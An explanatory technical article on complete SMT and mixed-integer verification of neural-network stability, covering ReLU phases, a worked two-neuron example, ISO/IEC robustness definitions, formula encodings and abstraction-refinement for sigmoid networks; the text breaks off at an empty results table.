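# Complete SMT-based verification of neural-network stability over an input domain, and why it stops scaling to deep models

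## Neural networks, tests and proofs

Neural-network verification tries to prove how a trained neural network behaves on every input in a given set, including inputs nobody has tried. Researchers most often study stability, which most papers call robustness. A network is stable if small changes to an input don't change its answer. For a small network, a computer can settle a stability claim by turning it into a logical formula and passing the formula to a solver, which returns either a proof or a concrete input on which the claim fails. The computation required grows steeply as networks get deeper and inputs get larger, so a second family of methods handles bigger networks but sometimes gives no answer.

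Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, trace the first attempts to verify neural networks to the early 2000s, mostly for avionics, and treat a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella as the start of the present line of work. Researchers have run VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification programs, since 2020.

### Layers, ReLU and phases

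A feed-forward neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers by passing them through a sequence of layers, where each layer's output is the next layer's input. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant (a bias) to each sum, and applies an activation function to the results. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes a layer as the function that sends x to f(Ax + b), where A is the matrix of weights, b the list of biases and f the activation function. A single weighted sum together with its activation is a neuron, and the layers between input and output are hidden layers. Training chooses the weights and biases, and verification starts once they are fixed. Image networks often use convolutional layers, in which each neuron depends on a small patch of the image and many neurons share weights. These layers fit the same definition,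 with most of the weights set to zero.

A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so stacking layers would achieve nothing without a nonlinear activation function between them. The most important activation function for verification is ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early and influential verifier, calls these the active and inactive cases. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) calls them the phases of the neuron.

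A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons is enough to show phases at work. Its hidden values are a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and a2 = ReLU(x1 - x2). It gives class B the score a1 + a2 and class A a constant score of 2.5, and the class with the higher score is its answer. Call it the example network. On the input (1, 0.5) the two sums are 1.5 and 0.5, both neurons are active, class B scores 2, and the answer is A. On the input (0.5, 1) the sums are 1.5 and -0.5, so the second neuron is inactive and class B scores 1.5. There are four combinations of phases, and in each of them the ReLUs drop out of the formula for class B:

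| First neuron | Second neuron | Where this happens | Score of class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 - x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 - x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 - x2 ≥ 0 | x1 - x2 |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 - x2 ≤ 0 | 0 |

Where a sum is exactly zero, both phases apply and give the same value.

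The same thing happens at any depth. Write D1 for a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron in the first hidden layer and a 0 for every inactive one, and D2 likewise for the second. With the phases fixed, applying ReLU is the same as multiplying by these matrices, so a network with two hidden layers computes

h1 = D1(W1·x + b1), h2 = D2(W2·h1 + b2), y = W3·h2 + b3.

Substituting each line into the next gives y = (W3·D2·W2·D1·W1)x + c, where c collects the constants. This function is affine in x, though the verification literature usually calls it linear. It holds only for inputs that produce those phases, and linear inequalities in x define that set of inputs. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, and each piece covers a flat-sided region. With n neurons there are 2^n possible patterns of phases, though some may never occur.

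### Adversarial examples and what tests leave open

Nobody can define mathematically what makes an image a picture of a cat, which is why people train networks for such tasks. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, concludes that proving a network fully correct is unrealistic, and that verification has to aim at narrower properties that can be defined. Stability became the main one because Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that a small, deliberately chosen change to an input, sometimes too small for a person to see, can change a network's answer to a wrong one. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. The change can also be made to a physical object. Albarghouthi cites work in which light vandalism to a stop sign could make a vehicle's vision system miss it.

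Ordinary testing runs the network on many inputs and checks the answers. Two networks in Bollig's lecture notes show how this can miss errors. The first computes the larger of its two inputs exactly. The second has the same structure but untidy weights of the kind that training produces. On the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), it returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, which are all close to the maximum. But on the input (-5, -5), all three of its hidden neurons output zero, and working through the weights gives an output of 0.07 instead of -5. The tests used only positive numbers, so they didn't show how the network behaves on other inputs.

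Even a large number of random tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a network fails on one hundred-millionth of the domain, meaning the set of inputs that the claim is about. A million tests drawn at random from the domain then have about a 99 per cent chance of missing every failure. Passing all of them is decent evidence that failures are rare, but an attacker can search for rare failures. Testing every input is not feasible either. Over the real numbers the domain is infinite, and rounding inputs to the values a computer can store still leaves too many to test. For example, if each of the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image may move by one grey level in either direction, there are up to 3^784 images to check, a number with 375 digits.

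An attack search is a smarter test that starts from an input and repeatedly nudges it in whatever direction most favours a wrong answer. Finding a wrong answer disproves the claim being checked, but a failed search doesn't prove it, because the search may have missed a failing input. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes SoundnessBench, a collection of problems in which every claim is false, so a verifier that reports a proof on any of them probably has a bug. Its designers planted some of the failing inputs where standard attack searches have trouble finding them.

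Testing is still useful. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* that it takes far less computation than verification and so works on full-size networks. Unlike complete verification, however, it can't guarantee that a network is stable over the whole input domain.

### What solvers decide

To cover an infinite domain, a program has to reason about whole regions of inputs at once. It can do this for ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. Verifiers use four general-purpose tools for this reasoning.

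A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. The formula "(p or q) and (not p or r)" is satisfiable because setting p and r to true makes it true. No assignment makes "(p or q) and not p and not q" true, so that formula is unsatisfiable.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides the same question when the true-or-false parts are statements such as inequalities between real numbers. Leofante and colleagues give the example "x ≥ y, and either y > 0 or x > 0, and y ≤ 0", which x = 1 and y = 0 satisfy. This format suits neural networks because the "or" can express that a ReLU neuron is either active or inactive.

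A linear program is a list of linear inequalities over real variables that must all hold, plus a linear quantity to maximize or minimize. Solving it determines whether any point satisfies all the inequalities and, if so, finds the best one. The inequalities cannot be joined by "or", and solving a linear program takes little computation by the standards of this field. Ehlers uses the fact that, once the phase of every neuron is fixed, a single linear program can determine whether some input breaks a linear requirement on the outputs.

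A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. A variable that must be 0 or 1 can represent a neuron's phase, which reintroduces the "or" and most of the computation it requires. Albarghouthi treats SMT over linear inequalities and mixed-integer programming as equivalent problems, and notes that mixed-integer solvers may sometimes be faster. He considers SMT more flexible because it can also combine linear inequalities with other kinds of statement, for example about the text-processing code around a network.

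### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

A verifier takes a network, a domain and a claim about the network's outputs over that domain, and returns one of three verdicts. "Proved" means the claim holds for every input in the domain. "Refuted" means it fails for at least one input, and a good verifier also returns such an input, called a counterexample. "Unknown" means the verifier could not decide. Papers often use the solver's terms instead. The solver searches for a counterexample, so "satisfiable" means refuted and "unsatisfiable" means proved.

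Refutations are easier to check than proofs. Anyone can run the network on a counterexample and see the claim fail, except in borderline cases where rounding matters, but a report of "proved" without supporting evidence has to be taken on trust. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that reflect this difference. When two verifiers disagree, the one reporting a refutation must produce a valid counterexample. A correct verdict of either kind earns 10 points, an unknown earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

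Two words describe what a verifier promises. It is sound if it never reports a claim as proved when the claim is false. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always ends in a proof or a counterexample and never in "unknown". Definitions of the second word vary a little. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, spell out that a complete verifier's refutations must be real ones, whereas *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) asks only that it recognise every true claim as true. A method can have either property without the other:

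- **Sound and complete.** Methods that give the exact behaviour of the network to an SMT or mixed-integer solver belong here, at least on paper; numerical errors can spoil the guarantee in practice. So does branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into cases until each is easy.
- **Sound but incomplete.** Some methods compute a range that certainly contains every value the output can take. If the whole range is acceptable, the claim is proved. If it is not, the offending values may be ones that the network never produces, and the verdict has to be what *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state. Tools for ordinary software that work this way often report a possible error instead, and Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, call the mistaken reports false alarms.
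- **Complete but unsound.** An attack search turns into this if its user reads "nothing found" as "proved". Such a verifier always reaches a verdict, its refutations are genuine, and it is right about every true claim. It is also wrong about every false claim whose counterexamples it misses.
- **Neither.** One can sample inputs, estimate how fast the output changes at its steepest, and work out from the estimate how far an input can safely move. If the samples miss the steepest place, the method may "prove" something false; if the estimate comes out high, the question stays open.

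Careful users of attack searches treat the result of a failed attack as unknown. The search is then sound only trivially, because it never reports a proof and so cannot report a false one. It is still worth running first, because it is quick and a counterexample makes further work unnecessary.

Completeness guarantees an answer only "given enough time and memory". The competition allows at most six hours for a whole set of problems, or 3.6 minutes each for a set of a hundred, and a complete verifier that runs out of time is no more informative than an incomplete one that gives up. The time needed depends on the phases. According to Katz and colleagues, a solver that treats each ReLU as a plain "either active or inactive" may, in the worst case, have to solve 2^n separate linear problems for n neurons. The networks they verified, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, have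 300 ReLU neurons each, and 2^300 is about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Their method skipped nearly all of those cases, but they also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

Computing output ranges, by contrast, can take little more work than running the network a few times, but the resulting range may be too wide to be conclusive. Most strong verifiers now combine the two approaches. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, first computes fast bounds on the outputs and splits the problem into cases if the bounds are inconclusive, so its running time depends largely on the number of splits.

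## What it means for a network to be stable over a domain

The international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023), which covers formal methods, defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. This makes stability a matter of degree, so a verifier needs a more specific question. The standard allows two forms. The closed form is whether the output's variation over a given domain stays under a given threshold, and the open form is what the largest domain is over which the network is stable.

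In both forms, the standard requires the property to hold throughout the domain, not only on a set of examples. A stability criterion must include at least the domain, the space of output values and the expected property. The statement "The network is 95 per cent robust" includes none of these. Two networks can be compared only on the same task, domain and objective, so radii measured around different images can't be used to rank them.

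ISO/IEC describe a domain by attributes of the environment. Their example for face capture includes faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, with typically more than 70 per cent of the face visible. Nobody has a good way to write that visibility condition as inequalities on pixel values, so verification papers mostly use a local domain, a small region around one known input.

### The property in symbols

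Let x0 be the known input and r the radius, the largest change allowed to any coordinate. The usual domain is the box

D = {x : |x_i - x0_i| ≤ r for every coordinate i}.

For a classifier, write f_k(x) for the score of class k, and c for the class that the network gives to x0. The network is stable over D if

f_c(x) > f_k(x) for every x in D and every class k other than c.

The strict inequality makes a tie count as a failure. A regression network returns a number instead of a class, and demanding exactly the same number everywhere would usually be pointless. Its stability property has a tolerance t:

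|f(x) - f(x0)| ≤ t for every x in D.

The tolerance t limits how far each output can be from f(x0), the output at x0. Two outputs on opposite sides of f(x0) can therefore differ by up to 2t, so a tolerance of 10 hours permits a total spread of 20 hours.

The terminology is still changing. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft of the part on statistical methods, uses "stability" only for output that doesn't change at all, and "sensitivity" for output that stays within a neighbourhood. By that usage, the regression property is a sensitivity property, though the mathematics is the same under either name.

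The box contains every real-valued point between its limits, whereas pixels in a digital image can only take certain values. A proof that the network is stable over the box therefore covers every digital image inside it. A counterexample, however, may have a pixel value such as 103.4, which a camera that records only whole numbers can't produce. It shows that the network is unstable over the box, but the network may still be stable over the digital images in it.

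In the example network, class A scores 2.5 and class B scores 0 at x0 = (0, 0), so the answer is A. Over the box of radius r, both x1 and x2 lie between -r and r. Depending on the phases, class B's score is 2·x1, x1 + x2, x1 - x2 or 0. Its maximum is 2r, which it reaches everywhere on the right-hand edge of the box, where x1 = r. Class A therefore wins everywhere in the box exactly when 2r < 2.5, or r < 1.25. At r = 1.25, the input (1.25, 0) produces a tie. At r = 1.3, the input (1.3, 0) is a counterexample because it gives class B a score of 2.6.

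### Finding the largest stable domain

Finding the largest radius at which a network is stable around x0 reduces to a series of yes-or-no checks at fixed radii. Each box around x0 contains all the smaller ones, so a network that is stable at one radius is also stable at every smaller radius, and any counterexample remains a counterexample at every larger radius. A single threshold therefore separates the stable radii from the unstable ones, and a binary search can find it.

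For the example network, start with 0 as a radius known to be stable and 2 as one known to fail, since (2, 0) gives class B a score of 4. Then test the midpoint each time:

| Radius tested | Peak score of class B | Verdict | Threshold now lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | proved | 1 and 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | refuted | 1 and 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 2.5 (a tie) | refuted | 1 and 1.25 |
| 1.125 | 2.25 | proved | 1.125 and 1.25 |

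Each query halves the interval, and eleven queries narrow it to less than 0.001. Counterexamples can speed up the search. If the verifier refutes radius 1.5 with the input (1.3, 0.2), where class B scores 2.6, then radius 1.3 also fails and the search can lower its upper limit to 1.3.

The search requires a definite answer at every step. If a verifier returns "unknown" at radius 1.2, the threshold could be above or below 1.2. An incomplete verifier can still provide a lower limit, the largest radius it proved stable, and an attack search can provide an upper limit, the distance to the nearest counterexample it found. The gap between these limits may be wide.

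"Largest" can also mean more than one thing. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), the overview that opens the series, lists a "maximum stable space" among the goals of formal methods, but a space can grow in more than one direction. Suppose x1 may move by up to w1 and x2 by up to w2. The example network is then stable exactly when w1 < 1.25 and w1 + w2 < 2.5. The box with widths 0.5 and 1.9 meets both conditions, but neither it nor the square of radius 1.25 contains the other. A single radius measures how far all inputs can move together, so it can understate how far one of them can move while the network stays stable.

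### Properties close to stability

A network can be stable without being correct, because the definition takes c from the network's own output. For example, a network that labels every image "cat" is stable. Many specifications take x0 from a test set and use its true label as c, which also requires the network to classify x0 correctly. ISO/IEC's example starts from an image that the network correctly classifies as a car.

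The 2023 standard defines **sensitivity** as the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change, so it is roughly the inverse of stability. ISO/IEC recommend stability criteria for decisions such as classification, and sensitivity criteria for regression and interpolation. A sensitivity analysis can also identify which inputs cause the variation. In the example network, moving x1 alone from the origin can raise class B's score by 2r, while moving x2 alone can raise it by only r.

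A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. With distance measured as the largest change in any coordinate, class B's score has L = 2. At the origin, class A leads by 2.5, so the input must move at least 2.5/2 = 1.25 before class B can tie, and this is also the exact radius. Around (-1, 0), the lead and the guaranteed radius are the same, but the true radius is 1.75 because class B's score stays at zero for the first part of the move. A Lipschitz bound can therefore prove stability, but failing to prove it this way doesn't show that the network is unstable. The proof also requires L to be a true upper bound. The ISO/IEC draft describes a method that estimates a local Lipschitz constant statistically and derives from it the smallest change that could alter the decision. It advises using such estimates only to compare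 networks. An estimate that is too low would give too large a radius.

A network that controls a system affects its own next input. A **reachability** property concerns whether the whole system can, over repeated steps, enter a given set of states, such as a collision between two aircraft. Checking it requires a model of how the surroundings respond to each action. Stability at every step doesn't rule out a collision, since a controller's commands can be steady and still lead to one.

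In control engineering, "stability" describes how a system behaves over time. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) considers systems whose state x changes at a rate g(x) and which have a resting point. Such a system is asymptotically stable if it stays near the resting point and converges to it. A proof can use a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like function that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every path the system can take, so that ∇V(x)·g(x) < 0. Abate and colleagues train a neural network to serve as V, use an SMT solver to search for a state that violates one of these conditions, add that state to the training data and repeat. For one system with two variables, over a circle of radius 100, the solver rejected two candidates and proved the third correct.

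The two meanings are easy to confuse because both involve a network, a domain and an SMT solver, but neither kind of stability implies the other. A Lyapunov network's output must vary across the domain, since it is zero at one point and positive everywhere else. A controller that always issues the same command has a perfectly stable output, but the machine it controls may still be unstable.

**Global robustness.** ISO/IEC describe global properties as guarantees over all possible inputs. They are easier to write for a system such as aircraft collision avoidance, where each input has a physical meaning and a known valid range, than for images. The local definition can't simply be stretched to cover everything, because a classifier that gave the same answer to all possible inputs would be useless. A global property compares pairs of inputs instead:

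for all x and x' in D with |x_i - x'_i| ≤ r for every i, the network gives x and x' the same class.

Both inputs are now unknown, so a solver has to handle two copies of the network at once, with twice as many neurons. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's original specification format could not express properties that apply one network several times. A new version of the format, released in 2026, is meant to fix this.

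The pairwise property is too strong for classifiers. The example network assigns class A at (1.24, 0), where class B scores 2.48, and class B at (1.26, 0), where class B scores 2.52. Every classifier that assigns more than one class on a connected domain has pairs like this on either side of a decision boundary, however small r is. Workable versions have to either make an exception, such as for inputs on which the network has low confidence, or put a tolerance on the scores.

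### Where a stability proof misleads

If a network misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign and keeps doing so for every small change to the image, a verifier will correctly report it as stable. A larger stable radius would be worse, since the same mistake would cover more images. ISO/IEC therefore require prior information about the expected output and recommend stability criteria where the right answer is known to be similar across the domain.

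The right answer may also change inside the domain. Suppose the true boundary between the classes in the example runs along x1 = 1. A proof of stability at radius 1.2 then guarantees that the network is wrong on every input in the domain with x1 between 1 and 1.2. The same conflict limits the radius for any network. Two boxes of radius r overlap whenever their centres differ by at most 2r in every coordinate. If the centres belong to different classes, an input in the overlap would have to receive both labels, so no network can be both correct at the two centres and stable over the two boxes. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.5 is already too large, because a uniform mid-grey image lies in the box around every image. The radius must therefore be less than half the distance between the closest inputs of different classes.

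Regression properties can avoid this problem by letting the target vary with the input. One benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* uses a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The benchmark approximates the controller with several linear models, each covering its own region, and the verifier has to check that the controller's output stays within a margin of the linear model's output. This allows the controller's output to vary a lot over a region, as long as it stays close to the linear model's. For chaotic systems, where nearby inputs can have widely different right answers, ISO/IEC advises against using stability properties except to compare networks.

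A domain can also leave out changes that matter in practice. One of ISO/IEC's examples of a local property is that every rotation of a car image by up to 5 degrees still counts as a car. On an image 28 pixels wide, a 5-degree rotation moves a point ten pixels from the centre by almost a whole pixel. Along a sharp edge between black and white, this changes some pixels by most of their range. A box with a radius of 0.1 doesn't contain the rotated image, so a proof over the box doesn't cover it. A box large enough to contain the rotated image would also contain a uniformly grey one. The better domain is the set of rotated images, described by a single number, the angle. This set is a curve through the space of images rather than a box, and the verifier must have an exact or safely approximate description of how each pixel depends on the angle. The same difficulty arises with changes of lighting,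 reflections and slight shifts in a patient's position during a medical scan.

Robustness in the broad sense covers all of these changes and more. The 2021 overview defines it as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances, including hardware failures. ISO/IEC note there that a robust system can be unstable and a stable one not robust, though they consider stability a strong indicator of robustness. A classifier would be robust but unstable if its accuracy stayed at 90 per cent under noise while the images it got wrong changed each time. The network that labels everything "cat" is stable but not robust, because its performance drops when the images contain more dogs.

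### An industrial specification

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment manufacturer, has published a realistic example. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) describes a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical parts such as bearings. Its input is a time window of sensor measurements, and its output is a single number. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground, according to *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 collaboration between the company and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. A good estimate lets an airline replace a bearing when it is wearing out instead of on a fixed schedule.

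The specification covers three convolutional networks with ReLU activations, between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters, and 400 to 800 inputs. A script picks reference points at random from a test set and generates properties around them. Engineers supply a further group of properties that don't depend on a reference point:

| Property | Inputs allowed | What the estimate must do |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40% | stay close to its value at the reference point |
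| Monotonicity | inputs shift in one direction, by 5% to 20% | move in the expected direction |
| If-then | inputs lie anywhere in given ranges | lie in an expected range |

Kirov and Rollini call the first of these stability, and it is the regression property with a different domain. Let S be the set of inputs that may change and p the permitted percentage, written as a fraction. If p is relative to the reference reading, the domain is

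D = {x : |x_i - x0_i| ≤ p·|x0_i| for i in S, and x_i = x0_i for every other i},

and the estimate must satisfy |f(x) - f(x0)| ≤ t throughout it. The ranges for p and for the size of S were already the same in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). Neither competition report gives the tolerance t, or specifies whether the percentages refer to the reading or to the sensor's full range. A complete criterion in ISO/IEC's sense therefore has to come from the individual property files, which set numerical limits on the inputs and outputs.

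The changes are large but affect few inputs, either 16 out of 400 (4 per cent) or 2 out of 800 (0.25 per cent). All the others stay fixed at their recorded values. A proof of this kind covers a few corrupted readings well. It covers a miscalibrated sensor only if S includes that sensor's reading at every time step in the window, and it doesn't cover slight noise on all the sensors at once.

The monotonicity property might require that a rise in vibration never lengthens the estimated life. It compares two outputs but needs only one copy of the network, because the reference point x0 is fixed and f(x0) is a known number. The robustness property allows overestimates and underestimates of the same size, although overestimating the life of a worn bearing is usually more dangerous. It also does not test whether f(x0) was a good estimate. The if-then properties can catch a network that is stable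 but wrong, because the expected range comes from engineers' knowledge of the bearing rather than from the network's output.

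## Writing the stability question as a formula

A stability property makes a claim about every input in the domain, whereas an SMT solver searches for one set of values that makes a formula true. Verifiers close this gap by giving the solver the negation of the property. For a classifier that gives x0 the class c, the negation is

there is an x in D and a class k other than c such that f_k(x) ≥ f_c(x).

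Negation turns "for every" into "there is" and ">" into "≥" with the two sides swapped. Any x that satisfies the negated statement is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the network is stable.

Some solvers also accept formulas that keep the "for every", but Abate and colleagues, who faced the same choice when checking their Lyapunov functions, note that large formulas of this kind are generally hard to solve. Their negated formula is satisfied by any state that violates the first condition or the second, and they send the two halves to the solver as separate queries. The regression property splits in the same way. One query checks whether f(x) > f(x0) + t for some x in D, and the other checks whether f(x) < f(x0) - t for some x in D. The property fails if either query has a solution and holds if neither does.

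### Building the formula

The formula has a variable for each input, each weighted sum, each neuron's output and each class score. The weights and biases are constants.

The domain adds two inequalities per input, x0_i - r ≤ x_i and x_i ≤ x0_i + r. Each weighted sum adds one equality, which sets the variable z to the previous layer's outputs times their weights, summed, plus the bias. Convolutional and averaging layers are encoded the same way, because they also compute weighted sums. All these constraints are linear and must hold together, so a linear program could handle them.

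As Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) point out in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, only the activation functions fail to fit this pattern. A ReLU neuron with sum z and output a needs an "or", which logicians call a disjunction:

(z ≥ 0 and a = z) or (z ≤ 0 and a = 0).

The first case is the active phase and the second the inactive one.

Many image networks also have max-pooling layers, which output the largest value in each small group of neurons. For a group of four, the output m must satisfy

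m ≥ a1, m ≥ a2, m ≥ a3, m ≥ a4, and (m = a1 or m = a2 or m = a3 or m = a4).

The inequalities make m at least as large as every value in the group, and the disjunction prevents it from being larger than all of them. A verifier that supports only ReLU can instead use the identity max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p - q), applying it three times to get the maximum of four numbers.

The last part of the formula is the condition that the label changes. For a network that recognizes the ten digits and classifies x0 as a 7, this condition is a disjunction of nine inequalities, f_0(x) ≥ f_7(x) or f_1(x) ≥ f_7(x) and so on. The disjunction can also be split into nine queries, one for each rival class. One satisfiable query then refutes stability, but a proof requires all nine to be unsatisfiable.

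For the example network at r = 1, class B is the only rival. The complete formula is the following list, in which every line must hold:

```
-1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1
-1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
z1 = x1 + x2
z2 = x1 - x2
(z1 ≥ 0 and a1 = z1) or (z1 ≤ 0 and a1 = 0)
(z2 ≥ 0 and a2 = z2) or (z2 ≤ 0 and a2 = 0)
yA = 2.5
yB = a1 + a2
yB ≥ yA
```

The formula has eight variables, but x1 and x2 determine the other six. Any solution therefore contains an input on which the real network gives class B at least as high a score as class A.

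### The mixed-integer form

The mixed-integer form replaces each neuron's "or" with a variable d that must be 0 or 1. It also needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the sum z over the domain. If l is negative and u positive, these constraints describe the neuron exactly:

a ≥ z, a ≥ 0, a ≤ z - l(1 - d), a ≤ u·d.

Setting d = 1 turns the third constraint into a ≤ z. Together with a ≥ z this gives a = z, and a ≥ 0 then makes z non-negative, so the neuron is active. The fourth constraint becomes a ≤ u, which holds anyway. Setting d = 0 turns the fourth constraint into a ≤ 0, so a = 0 and z can't be positive. The third constraint becomes z ≥ l, which also holds already.

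In the example network at r = 1, both sums range from -2 to 2. With l = -2 and u = 2, each neuron's constraints become

a ≥ z, a ≥ 0, a ≤ z + 2(1 - d), a ≤ 2d.

On the input (0.5, 1), the second neuron's sum is -0.5. Choosing d = 1 would require a to be at most -0.5 and at least 0, which is impossible. Choosing d = 0 gives a = 0, the correct output.

The program also needs an objective. It can minimize class A's lead, yA - yB, instead of requiring yB ≥ yA. The network is stable if the smallest lead is above zero, and the size of that lead shows how close the network comes to switching to class B.

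The bounds have to be valid. At r = 1.3, the counterexample (1.3, 0) gives both neurons of the example network an output of 1.3. With u = 1 for both, the constraints would exclude this input and limit class B's score to 2, so the solver would wrongly report that the network is stable.

Loose but valid bounds don't change the answer, but they can make it much slower to find. Solvers begin by letting d be a fraction, which allows a neuron whose sum is 0 to output up to 1 if its bounds are -2 and 2, but up to 10 if they are -20 and 20. Tight bounds can also remove d altogether. In the example network, over the box of radius 0.2 around (1, 0.5), the first sum lies between 1.1 and 1.9 and the second between 0.1 and 0.9, so both neurons are active everywhere in the box. Their constraints reduce to a1 = z1 and a2 = z2, and a single linear program answers the stability question. Each disjunction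 in the SMT formula is also left with only one case.

Urban and Miné describe several ways to obtain bounds. The fastest is interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest values that the terms of a sum can take to get a lower bound, and the largest values to get an upper bound. Matteo Fischetti and Jason Jo go through the network layer by layer and use the mixed-integer solver to minimize and maximize each neuron's value. This gives tight bounds but takes much longer. The verifier MIPVerify starts with interval arithmetic and solves linear programs only for neurons whose phase is still undecided.

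Some versions of the encoding replace both bounds with a single number M, the larger of -l and u. If z ranges from -1 to 10, M is 10, and the third constraint becomes a ≤ z + 10(1 - d) instead of a ≤ z + (1 - d). The encoding is still exact, but looser than the one with separate bounds.

Most complete verifiers use one yes-or-no choice for each undecided neuron. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) shows that some neurons in the last hidden layer don't need one. If the solver is minimizing class A's lead and a neuron's output a increases that lead, the minimization pushes a down to the larger of z and 0, so the constraints a ≥ z and a ≥ 0 are enough. In the example network, A's lead is 2.5 - a1 - a2. Minimizing it pushes both outputs up, so both neurons still need the upper limits that contain d.

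According to Xu and colleagues, this halves the number of binary variables in the last hidden layer. They also prove that earlier layers allow no such saving if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. In their experiments, the new encoding alone cut verification time by up to 34.4 per cent compared with a standard mixed-integer encoding. Their full verifier gains more by treating each hidden layer in turn as the last one when computing bounds.

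### What each encoding makes exact

The SMT and mixed-integer formulas describe a ReLU network exactly, provided that the arithmetic has no rounding errors. Other encodings make different things exact:

| Encoding | Exact for | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear real arithmetic with "or", or mixed-integer | ReLU networks computed with real numbers | ignores rounding |
| Boolean | binarized networks | covers only this kind of network |
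| Bit-precise floating-point | the program that runs, including its rounding | needs every detail of the implementation |
| Nonlinear real arithmetic | sigmoid, tanh and softmax computed with real numbers | ignores rounding, and solvers may return only a possible solution |

In a **binarized network**, weights and neuron outputs are all +1 or -1. A neuron only has to count how many of its inputs agree in sign with their weights, so a formula over true-or-false variables can describe it exactly. Take a neuron with weights +1, +1 and -1 that outputs +1 when its sum is positive. If p, q and s are true when the corresponding inputs are +1, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least two of "p", "q" and "not s" are true:

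(p and q) or (p and not s) or (q and not s).

For neurons with hundreds of inputs, writing out every combination would take far too much space. Leofante and colleagues mention an alternative, pseudo-Boolean constraints, which state the count directly as "at least k of these are true". Urban and Miné report that one SAT-based method handled binarized networks with hundreds of neurons, and another handled thousands. The second method turned the question into a hardware circuit whose single output should always be zero. These results don't carry over to ordinary networks, since binarizing a network changes the function it computes.

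**Floating-point** formulas account for the way computers store most numbers with limited precision, commonly in 32 bits, and round after each operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|). Over the real numbers, SoftSign always increases with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, x = 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. A solver that works with real numbers will correctly prove that SoftSign never decreases, although the program's output sometimes does.

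A bit-precise formula represents each number by its bits and includes the rounding after every operation. It must also fix the order of the operations, because in floating-point arithmetic (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Model files usually don't specify such details, so Manino and colleagues check C programs that implement the networks. For functions such as tanh, the formula also has to match the mathematical library that the program uses. The resulting formulas are much harder to solve than real-valued ones, and a later section gives the measured results.

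### Sigmoid, tanh and softmax

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^-z), and tanh are smooth curves, so no finite list of linear cases describes them exactly. Softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities, also uses exponentials. It doesn't change which class ranks first, so a formula about the label can leave it out and compare the scores directly. To check a claim about the probabilities, such as that the network's confidence stays above 0.9, the formula usually has to include softmax.

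Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), replaced the sigmoid with a set of boxes that a solver could handle more easily. They divided the horizontal axis into intervals of width p and covered the curve over each interval with a box of height p/4, which is tall enough because the sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4. The boxes contain every true value of the sigmoid and many false ones, so using them gives a relaxation of the network. If no combination of values from the boxes violates the property, the real network can't violate it either.

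If the solver finds a violation, that violation may involve false values, so the program runs the real network on the input that the solver found. If the output breaks the property, the input is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the program divides p by a fixed factor and tries again with smaller boxes. Researchers call this method abstraction and refinement.

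Pulina and Tacchella tested it on a network that predicts the position of an industrial robot arm along one axis from the angles of its six joints. The network had three hidden neurons. The property was that its prediction, in metres, never leaves a given range:

| Range | Verdict | Rounds of refinement | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
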